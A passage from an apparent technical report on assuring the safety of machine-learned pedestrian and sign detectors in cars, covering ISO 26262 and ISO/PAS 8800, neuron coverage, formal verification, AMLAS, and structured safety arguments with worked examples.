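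All three methods would find real faults in supplier A's product, but unless the requirement mentions darkness, none would reveal that nobody has tested it at night.

### The 2018 assessment of ISO 26262

Salay and Czarnecki examined every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 to see whether it could apply to a component trained by supervised learning. They found that machine learning affects 14 of the requirements, which fall into three groups, and that the others apply unchanged.

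| Verdict | Number | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does not apply | 3 | Choice of programming language, coding guidelines, design principles for source code |
| Applies in part or after rewording | 5 | Specifying safety requirements, specifying software units, checking the requirements, deriving test cases, coverage of the code |
| Generally applies, sometimes with adapted methods | 6 | Detecting errors, handling errors, design notation, unit testing, test environment, verifying the finished unit |

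Salay and Czarnecki describe the last group, verification of the finished unit, as generally applicable but highly reliant on progress with interpretability. To quantify how well the methods fit learned models, they gave each recommended method one point and each highly recommended method two. Their score is the points for the methods that still work divided by the points for all methods, averaged over the four integrity levels.

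If the developer can interpret the model but has no specification, 50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods, by weight, remain usable. If the developer has a specification but cannot interpret the model, 97% of testing methods remain usable but only 26% of verification methods. The report gives no score for the case where both are missing, which is close to the situation of a pedestrian detector. Any method usable in that case would also be usable in the other two, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods could remain. The weights are a convention, and other researchers might classify some methods differently, but the gap between 97% and 26% is too large for that to matter much.

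The report proposes 12 new requirements. One is to check at the start of the project whether the function needs machine learning. If programmers can specify the function fully, they should program it. Others cover collecting the data, dividing them into training, validation and test sets, and choosing the most interpretable model that can do the job. Another is to analyse why a test passed or failed, since a detector may get the right answer for the wrong reason. The reworded requirement on specifications calls for the strongest partial specification available and a specification of the data set.

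In the earlier paper, Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components at all, partly because the standard assumes a particular style of programming. They recommended a more general change, that the standard state what a technique is for rather than its details. For example, instead of banning the use of the same variable name twice, it could require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer. A company would then have to explain why its technique serves the purpose, so the proposal goes some way towards a goal-based standard.

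The assessment is now mainly of historical interest. It covered the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in December 2018, four months after the report appeared. ISO/PAS 8800 now adapts the standard to learned components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that this document extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and does not replace them. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the focus has shifted from the implementation to the data and the tools, which many of the requirements proposed by Salay and Czarnecki address.

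### Coverage measures for networks

For coverage of the code, Salay and Czarnecki suggested measures designed for networks, including neuron coverage, which a system called DeepXplore had introduced in 2017. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a test set T and a network with N neurons, where oₙ(x) is the output of neuron n for input x, it is

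(number of neurons n for which the largest oₙ(x) over all x in T is above t) ÷ N.

Unlike branch coverage, this measure depends on the model's parameters. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys criteria that track groups of neurons within a layer or paths across several layers. They share a weakness, which is that nobody knows what any particular neuron should do. An untested branch in a braking program may be the one that releases the brake, but an inactive neuron does not correspond to any known situation on the road.

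Some of the newer measures also fail as measures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, examine Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023 that is based on how widely the outputs of the neurons in a layer vary and on how they vary together. For a single neuron it reduces to the variance. If two test images produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. If the tester adds two images with outputs of +5 and −5, it drops to

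(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5.

The larger test set contains everything in the smaller one, yet it scores lower. The proposal for Neural Coverage counts new tests only when they raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. With the +10 and −10 images first, the score is 100 and the other two never count. In the reverse order, the score rises from 25 to 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a carmaker could not ask a supplier for "90% coverage" in a contract.

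Criteria with a fixed threshold, such as the original neuron coverage, do not have these arithmetical problems, but a high score may not mean that the tests have found the errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of criteria on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria respond to novelty and hardly at all to mistakes. Coverage was a better measure of variety, tracking the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between input categories in 30 of 33.

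These results come from text models, so the measures may behave differently for a camera-based detector. But Kim and colleagues, whose examples are images, also warn against treating coverage as a measure of how well a test set reveals faults. A test set of only unusual cases might reveal many errors while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. Neuron coverage may help a supplier notice that its test images are all alike, but it is not evidence that the detector is correct.

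### Proofs about networks

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, which tests cannot do. ISO 26262 lists it as a method for software units, and Salay and Czarnecki thought developers could adapt it to neural networks if they had a partial specification to prove.

The usual property for image networks is local robustness. The engineer takes an image x and a small number ε, and tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every image x′ with

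|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Many tools pass ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the car brakes whenever the output is above 0.3, the tool has proved that it brakes for all of these infinitely many inputs. In a large network, the ranges widen from layer to layer until the tool can prove nothing from them. The tool then splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

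*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems in an annual contest for tools that verify neural networks. One network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Networks that recognise traffic signs have 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million, and the properties to be checked range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A tool that ran out of time scored nothing.

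A network's architecture can also make it hard to verify. The contest included two vision transformers, a type of network that many recent image systems use. Because of this difficulty, their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Both classify only about 60% of tiny test images correctly. The task was to prove that the classification stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, a change no driver would notice.

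A proof of this kind would add little to the safety case for a pedestrian detector. It would show only that the detector is stable around the images the supplier chose. The detector could pass on all of them and still miss a person in a dark coat, because the image of that person would not be within 1/255 of any test image. A proof that covered every pedestrian would again need the missing specification, because the engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

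One benchmark in the contest gets around this with a second network, which generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool tries to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one across a small range of distances and of four other numbers that vary the scene. This is much closer to what a carmaker wants to know. However, "a vehicle at 20 metres" then means whatever the generator learned, so the supplier needs separate evidence that the generated images resemble real roads.

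Formal verification works best when a component has few inputs and engineers can state rules about what those inputs mean. The aerospace company Collins, for example, contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, with properties that require the prediction to lie in an expected range when the readings do. The supplier of such a component can prove something useful. For camera images, a proof supplements tests, and an assessor also has to trust the tool. The contest's rules allow for mistakes by the tools, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

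### Errors that developers cannot repair one by one

ISO 26262 requires unit tests to show that software does what its specification says. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every test failure is serious, at every integrity level, and that developers must assess each one carefully. Developers of ordinary programs can meet this demand because they can remove any error that a test finds.

Supplier B's detector missed the pedestrian in 4,500 of 90,000 frames (5%). An engineer spending ten minutes on each failure would need 750 hours to examine them all, and would find no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier could add the frames to the training data and retrain the model, but it would then need fresh frames for verification. Salay and colleagues also point out that training on slightly different data can produce a model with a very different internal structure, so earlier analyses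 may no longer apply.

They doubted that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for a high integrity level. They recommended fault tolerance instead, such as using two recognisers with different models and training data, so that a disagreement reveals a possible mistake. The two may still fail together if both training sets contain few people in dark clothes at night.

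A fixed list could still work for errors of this kind. ISO 26262 already tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures, since nobody can prevent them all. A standard could likewise specify a tolerable miss rate and require enough test frames to demonstrate it. The method tables for software fit these errors badly because they rely on finding faults and repairing them.

### How fast the standard changes

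The second edition of ISO 26262 is still current. ISO reviewed its software part, ISO (2018), in 2024 and left it unchanged. For the third edition, ISO began work on Part 7, which covers production and servicing, in October 2024. Part 8 contains the rules for development shared between customers and suppliers, and a twelve-week ballot on its draft opened on 14 October 2026, according to ISO (2026).

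The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the likely date for the third edition of ISO 26262, about nine years after the second. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported a plan to tailor the software part of this edition to machine learning.

Researchers introduced neuron coverage in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki suggested it as a substitute for code coverage in August 2018. If ISO had added it to its tables that December, suppliers would still be reporting it today, and an assessor would have little reason to refuse it, despite the results that Ren and colleagues published in 2026.

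The same history also supports caution about frequent revision. ISO left out neuron coverage, which turned out to be a weak measure, and a committee that revised its tables every year might have adopted several such measures. Developers also do not have to wait for a revision, since ISO 26262 lets them use an unlisted method if they give a rationale. Slow revision is therefore a stronger objection to naming particular techniques in a standard than to requiring activities that are unlikely to change, such as keeping test data separate from training data.

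The standards committees seem to have drawn a similar distinction. ISO (2026) has proposed a new Part 2 for its series on AI in road vehicles, with general requirements that do not depend on the technology. Later parts would add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO could then revise one of those parts without reopening the general requirements.

### What lists can still do

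The best argument for method tables is that a learned component comes with a lot of ordinary code. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating the charge of a car battery, explains that developers assess a conventional pre-processing program under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. The tables are as useful as ever for the camera software, the braking logic and the program that runs the network.

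Designers can extend this benefit by giving ordinary code more of the responsibility for safety. In one of Salay and Czarnecki's designs, when the learned detector is unsure about an object, a programmed fallback rule treats it as a pedestrian if it is less than eight feet tall. The tables apply fully to this rule. But the fallback doesn't start when the detector is confidently wrong, and applying the rule to every object would make the car treat dustbins as pedestrians. The listed methods suit the surrounding code but don't establish how often the detector itself fails.

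Committees have also begun to write new lists for learned models. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC (2026) has issued a 16-page draft on statistical methods for the same purpose. China is leading work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, with American co-leadership. In China Radio International's report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), the researcher Li Bo says the aim is to establish quantitative indicators. Li cites a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours of automated driving, which developers would break down into targets for the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

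New lists can fix the mismatch with code-based methods only to the extent that the new methods have been shown to work. A requirement to divide the data properly is well supported, because the danger of fitting the model to the test is well understood, but a requirement for 80% neuron coverage would not have comparable support. The Chinese proposal depends less on the quality of particular methods because it would require a result. A supplier would still have to show that its test represents the scenarios in question and explain how the figure for its detector was derived from the figure for the whole car.

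Finally, even an imperfect list sets a minimum level of effort for companies with little experience of safety work, as it does for ordinary software. This matters more for learned components than for most products, because a demonstration in good conditions can look impressive even if the work behind it was careless. The minimum also gives buyers a reason to reject the worst offers without studying them in detail.

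A minimum list of methods becomes a problem when people treat it as sufficient. HORIBA MIRA reports a "tick box" mentality among users of ISO 26262, although the standard mostly specifies what companies have to do and often leaves open how. A carmaker that receives completed checklists from two suppliers of pedestrian detectors knows that neither skipped the basics. To judge whether supplier A's daylight frames justify any confidence on a dark street, it needs A's reasoning as well as A's records.

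## How a safety argument for a learned component is built

A carmaker can inspect a supplier's safety reasoning if the supplier writes it as a structure of claims, each supported by smaller claims or, at the lowest level, by evidence. Engineers usually draw this structure as a diagram because readers of a long report easily lose track of which test supports which conclusion.

### The parts of an argument

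The most widely used diagrams follow Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Paterson and colleagues use it for learned components and describe six main elements. The examples here are for a pedestrian detector.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The detector finds pedestrians in at least 95% of daytime frames |
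| Strategy | How the author splits a claim into smaller ones | Argue separately for day and night |
| Context | The circumstances in which a claim holds | City streets, up to 60 km/h |
| Assumption | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | The windscreen in front of the camera is clean |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Miss rates differ most between day and night |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | A test report |

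"Supported by" arrows lead from a claim down to strategies, smaller claims and evidence, while "in context of" arrows attach the contexts, assumptions and justifications. Authors can openly admit a gap by using a special symbol to mark a claim as undeveloped. Readers benefit from checking the assumptions first, because a supplier can avoid supporting an awkward claim by listing it as an assumption. For example, a pedestrian detector looks much better if the author assumes that pedestrians wear clothes that stand out from the background.

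The other common form, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has only three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of an object, and evidence as something that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, so it fills the roles of both the strategy and the justification in GSN.

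Neither notation shows whether the evidence is good enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

### Risk arguments and confidence arguments

Suppose supplier A claims that its detector misses pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 5% of frames, and offers a test in which it missed them in 2%. The claim and the test result belong to the risk argument, which covers the hazard and how the design controls it. A sceptical carmaker will also ask whether the test images resemble real streets and whether the people who labelled them noticed every pedestrian. The answers make up the confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the risk argument.

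One can tell the two kinds of claim apart by asking what would follow if a claim were false. If the detector misses more than 5% of pedestrians, people on the road are in more danger. If the test labels are wrong, the danger is the same, but nobody knows how great it is.

If an author mixes the safety argument with the confidence argument, details about documents and staff obscure how the hazard is controlled. GSN therefore has an assurance claim point, a marker on the diagram where the author can attach a separate confidence argument. Habli and colleagues also separated the two in their missile example, using process records to justify trust in the test evidence.

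### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a machine-learned component during its development. It first appeared as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The journal version by Paterson and colleagues has six stages, with 18 activities and 36 labelled documents. Each stage comes with a pattern, a GSN argument with blanks for the developer to fill in, so suppliers who use AMLAS produce similarly structured arguments. If a stage reveals a problem, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

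| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Requirements that developers can measure on a model; results of checking them | The new requirements are a valid translation of the old ones |
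| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification data; a log and validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Training | Requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results | The development of the model was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data | The model meets each requirement on inputs it has not met before |
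| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and its environment | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and integration tests | The component still meets its safety requirements in the finished system |

Paterson and colleagues apply all six stages to a stop-sign detector. Scoping sets the requirements described earlier, such as finding the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and limits frames with a falsely reported sign to 1%. These requirements would also apply to a component that used no machine learning. The argument assumes that the analysis of the whole vehicle has identified the right requirements. If that analysis overlooked a hazard, the omission would persist through the five later stages.

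In the second stage, developers turn the requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. For the stop signs, they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false detections and position errors. A detector might reach 0.90 with few misses and many false detections, or the reverse, so the score alone does not show that the detector meets the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues accept that a single threshold rarely captures safety, and expect developers to show that a model with this score also meets the original requirements. Developers can ask experts to review the translation, or simulate a vehicle whose detector meets the new requirements and see how it behaves.

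The score also has to hold when conditions change. The example varies rain, fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. With three or four levels of each, there are

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. In the third stage, the developers have to find images of every combination that can occur.

At the data stage, the data must be relevant (resembling what the component will meet in use), complete (covering all the conditions), accurate (with correct measurements and labels) and balanced (with enough examples of each class). In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

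Training produces many candidate models, and developers choose among those that meet the requirements by weighing misses against false detections. They record this choice and their reasons in the development log. They also record, for instance, why they started from a network previously trained for an autonomous truck.

For verification, people independent of the development team assemble deliberately difficult images, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The miss rate on these images therefore does not predict the miss rate on the road. In another test, they add more and more artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then argue that fog in normal driving stays below that level.

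In the last stage, the developers repeat the verification on the car's computer, because it may run a compressed version of the model that stores its parameters less precisely. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use.

In the finished diagram, the verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements. The arguments about data and training attach at assurance claim points, as reasons for confidence.

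### How well AMLAS has worked in practice

Paterson and colleagues report several applications of AMLAS. One team applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as an unsafe treatment. Another team built a full argument for a wildfire detection system, organised around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Clinical use of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard that the design analysis had not identified. The system could correctly find cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue.

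These applications suggest that people can use the method in different fields. Nobody compared it with another method, so the applications do not show that it leads to safer products or better arguments. Paterson and colleagues report "some evidence of applicability" and are still running their own case studies. They also leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid over a system's life.

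The most informative test so far is by Borg and colleagues, who worked independently of the York group. They limited their simulated braking system to rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and still needed 34 documents. A run-time monitor rejected detections that looked unlike the training images, so that the car would not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
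|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone did not meet the limit on false detections. Adding the monitor brought the system within all three limits, but the system then missed about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. It missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians.

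The figure of 2.3% in the last row meets the 3% limit used in the results but not the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. Readers can find this discrepancy because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the results. In all 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios, the system started to brake at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios where the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres away. The safety argument therefore needs a claim about the car as well as one about the detector.

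### A partial argument for supplier A

The carmaker in the earlier example wants emergency braking on city streets by day and night. Supplier A's detector found the pedestrian in 98% of 400,000 daytime frames. The list below is an invented safety argument for this detector, with claims marked G and evidence marked E.

- G1. Missed pedestrians do not make emergency braking unacceptably unsafe.
  - Context: city streets, day and night, up to 60 km/h.
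  - Assumption: the misses do not cluster on a few people.
  - Strategy: argue that the limit on misses is strict enough, that the detector keeps to it, and that the car copes when the detector becomes unreliable.
  - G2. The car brakes in time if the detector misses pedestrians in at most 5% of frames within 50 metres.
    - E1. The carmaker's braking simulations.
  - G3. The detector misses pedestrians in at most 5% of frames within 50 metres.
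    - Strategy: argue separately for day and night.
    - G4. It keeps to this limit by day.
      - E2. Test report: 2% missed in 400,000 frames.
      - Confidence in E2:
        - G5. The test frames cover the conditions on city streets by day.
          - E3. Counts of frames by weather, distance, clothing and how much of the person is hidden.
        - G6. The labels mark every pedestrian in the test frames.
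          - E4. A second team's labels for 5,000 random frames, made without seeing the first labels.
        - G7. The test frames did not influence training.
          - E5. A log of who used which data.
    - G8. It keeps to this limit by night. (Undeveloped.)
  - G9. The car notices on the road when the detector is unreliable and responds safely.
    - E6. Track tests of a monitor that compares the camera's detections with the radar's.

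The argument fails as it stands because G3 needs both G4 and G8, and A has no evidence for G8. A could record images at night or narrow the context to daylight, in which case the carmaker would need another way for the car to brake after dark.

The assumption about clustering also needs attention, because the simulations in E1 would be too optimistic if it were wrong. A could replace the assumption with a claim, supported by counts of pedestrians the detector missed in several consecutive frames. Borg and colleagues measured something similar with their sequences of five frames.

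### Removing the evidence on label quality

Suppose the carmaker learns that the second team never relabelled the 5,000 frames and strikes out E4. G6 then has no support. Since G6 is one of the reasons for trusting the test report, G4 loses support too, and so, in turn, do G3 and G1. G2, G7 and G9 are unaffected. G5 loses part of its support, because counts of pedestrians by distance or clothing depend on the labels, although counts of frames by weather do not.

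E2 is still in the diagram and the figure is still 98%, but a reader can now conclude less from it. A test compares the detector's output with the labels, so if the labellers overlooked a man behind a parked van and the detector also missed him, the test records no error. If the detector found him, the test records a false detection. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that poor labels can make a model look either better or worse than it is.

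A short calculation shows how much might be at stake. Let u be the share of pedestrian frames in which the labellers overlooked the person, and q the detector's miss rate on those frames. The true miss rate is then

r = (1 − u) × 2% + u × q.

The value of q is probably high, because labellers tend to overlook small or partly hidden people, who are also hard for a detector to find. If q is 50%, r reaches the 5% limit when u is about 6%.

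Error rates of this size occur in practice. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the objects missing from the original labels equalled 8.4% of the number originally labelled. The figure was 3.6% when counting only fairly large objects on which the new labellers largely agreed. These figures include other road users, but they lie on either side of 6%, so the carmaker could not tell whether A's detector meets its limit.

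The estimates vary even more for pedestrians. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a check of 1,497 images from KITTI, another driving data set, whose original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The errors came to between 4% and 76% of that number, depending on how small or doubtful a figure still counted as a pedestrian. Supplier A would therefore need to define which figures count as pedestrians before the carmaker could interpret the supplier's relabelling results.

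Penquitt and colleagues also found that better labels changed the measured performance of detectors but left their ranking largely the same. If A and B had tested their detectors on the same images, the carmaker could have some confidence in which was better despite label errors. But the suppliers used different images, so errors in A's labels could change which detector scores higher.

The list does not include the labels of A's training images. Wrong labels can make the detector worse, but a sound test would measure the resulting performance. AMLAS is stricter because its accuracy claim covers the training data as well as the test data. Without evidence for that claim, the claim that the data are sufficient would fail, and the arguments for training and verification would be weaker too.

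### What happens when the model is retrained

Suppose supplier A adds night images to its training data and trains a new model. The diagram looks the same, but some of its evidence describes the old detector, which A no longer sells.

E2 becomes invalid, and A has to repeat the test by day as well as by night, because the new model may be worse in daylight. A must update E5 to show that nobody used the test frames in the new round of training. A should also repeat the track tests in E6, since the monitor now works with a different detector. The braking simulations, the counts of test frames and the label check remain valid as long as the carmaker's system and the test frames stay the same.

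*The missing link* (2021) presents an argument structure for perception components that is designed to limit the effects of this kind of change. Its claims follow from the task, such as finding pedestrians, and are largely independent of the model that performs it. After retraining, developers recompute the miss rates at the bottom of the argument, and the limits in the higher claims follow from these rates automatically. This works only while the task stays the same. If A's detector also began to predict where pedestrians will walk, the argument would need new claims.

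A safety argument can also fail even if the model is unchanged. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a driverless factory vehicle whose safety case treats braking for a non-existent object as a nuisance rather than a danger, on the assumption that whatever follows the vehicle keeps a safe distance. On another shop floor, where traffic follows more closely, the same mistake could cause a collision.

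Developers traditionally trace the effects of a system change on safety evidence by hand (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*). Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that automates part of this. Its users attach keywords such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence and, where they can, rewrite the evidence as a formula. When the braking distance changes, the tool searches for the affected evidence and can recalculate some of the formulas. If everything remains valid, the developers only update the stored values. Otherwise they try to restore the evidence, perhaps by collecting more data, and if that fails they have to restructure the argument. The method depends on users choosing the right keywords, and Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the tests as a precaution.

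According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should name the versions of the model and the system, and the supplier should state which changes require a new validation. In A's argument, G3 would name a specific version of the detector, so the carmaker could see immediately that a test report for an earlier version no longer supports the claim.

### Stating doubts and measuring confidence

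Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, extends CAE by making authors write down objections, called defeaters, to their own arguments. For supplier A, one defeater would be that labellers overlook people who are half hidden. The author can refute it, for example with the results of a second round of labelling, or change the system or the argument to reduce its effect. If the author does neither, it becomes a residual doubt, which someone has to accept before the system goes into use, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains.

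Assurance 2.0 also limits authors to five types of reasoning step. They can make an abstract claim concrete, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, calculate a result or bring in evidence. A step can have a side claim, which states why the reasoning is valid. When supplier A splits G3 into day and night, the side claim would be that these two parts cover every hour the car drives. Writing this claim down would prompt A to ask which part covers dusk.

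The aim of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This standard is hard for a pedestrian detector to meet because nobody can list everything it might encounter on a road. For learned components, the most useful part of Assurance 2.0 is probably its written record of doubts, because a buyer can ask why each one no longer matters.

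That record is only as good as the objections in it, and an author might raise weak ones because they are easy to dismiss, or fail to think of the important ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts found in published safety cases, which gives authors a starting point, although nobody has yet tested the classification with users. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for each doubt, with fields for the reasons behind it, the assumptions and the possible impact. The reasons matter most when the author dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use them to check whether the dismissal was fair.

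Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, found that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide up a large argument, so people writing one may overlook whole topics and the doubts that come with them. Their template covers 15 steps in a vehicle's life, from collecting requirements to updating cars on the road. Each step has branches for people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment, which makes 90 branches in all. Used as a checklist for the argument's contents, the template would probably have prompted supplier A to examine its test data, but it does not determine whether daytime images are enough.

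Other researchers put numbers on confidence. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the judgement about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures in a test,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

Herd and Heinemann give the example of a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The formula treats the test data as perfect, so they add further uncertainty for what they do not know about the quality of the data. Supplier A would also need this added uncertainty if it had not checked its labels. Somebody still has to choose how much to add, and the result depends on that choice.

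Their method also updates the figures while the car drives. A monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the cones in range. Belief in the claim rises slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately when there is one. The simulation supplies the true number of cones. On a real road, the monitor would have to get that number from another source, such as a second sensor, and that source's errors would carry over to the monitor.

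In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) focus on when the safety argument is written. In their experience, car companies often write it at the end, from documents they have already collected, so it tends to follow whatever evidence exists. They want developers to write the first version during the concept phase, revise it with every design iteration and keep it up to date once the cars are on the road. Under this approach, supplier A would have written G8 before recording any test images, and could have sent its cars out at night to record some.

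## What current standards and regulations ask for

The main standards and regulations for AI in vehicles settle many of the development steps and the claims that a safety argument must contain, but leave developers to choose most of the numbers. In the argument for supplier A's detector, the carmaker and the supplier chose the limit of 5% missed frames, the distance of 50 metres and the 5,000 frames that have a second set of labels. A standard could have made some of the choices for them by setting a threshold such as the 5%, a metric such as the share of missed frames, a test method, the steps of development or the required claims.

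### ISO/PAS 8800 and the older car standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular techniques such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a customer or regulator requires it.

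ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older car standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not under ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. The carmaker does it for the whole vehicle under the older standards, then assigns safety requirements to the AI system.

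A component can need this treatment even if ISO 26262 gives it no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Learned perception software classifies roads as suitable or not. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer.

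The engineers rated this function QM, below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries, although drivers could normally prevent them. ISO 21448 therefore requires a closer look at the remaining risk. The engineers assumed this risk was too high without measuring it. Their example shows only that an analysis of faults can overlook such a hazard.

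### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work into phases, and the developer may have to return to an earlier phase because of findings in a later one. Hawkins lists many of the binding requirements in the stop-sign example he wrote for BSI, the British standards body. The table summarises them by phase.

| Phase | What the developer must do | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
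| Requirements | Trace each requirement to its source, justify that the requirements are adequate, and report any conditions in which the system does not meet them | Thresholds, such as 95% of frames |
| Design | Justify the type of AI, argue that the safety measures work, and examine differences between the development computer and the one in the car | Model, training method and safety measures |
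| Data | Define a life cycle for the datasets, analyse how gaps in them could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures | Sources, size and composition of the datasets |
| Verification and validation | Give every test case pass/fail criteria, and test the component both alone and inside the larger system | Test conditions and the criteria themselves |

The obligations continue after the car goes on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting data from the road, evaluating new risks, and retraining and reapproving the model. The developer also has to re-examine the assurance argument periodically. If supplier A's detector turned out to miss people on electric scooters, the supplier would have to revise its argument.

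The ISO document has a chapter on the assurance argument, which covers its context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and how to evaluate the result. An annex contains an example. ISO explains that it could not specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI in cars vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. It therefore concentrates on principles that each project can use to write its own argument.

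The document does name some methods. Annexes describe measures for designing and developing AI systems and typical performance metrics, but they are informative, so developers can use others. The requirements for testing are more specific. Developers must use an appropriate combination of methods from the software part of ISO 26262:

- analysing the requirements
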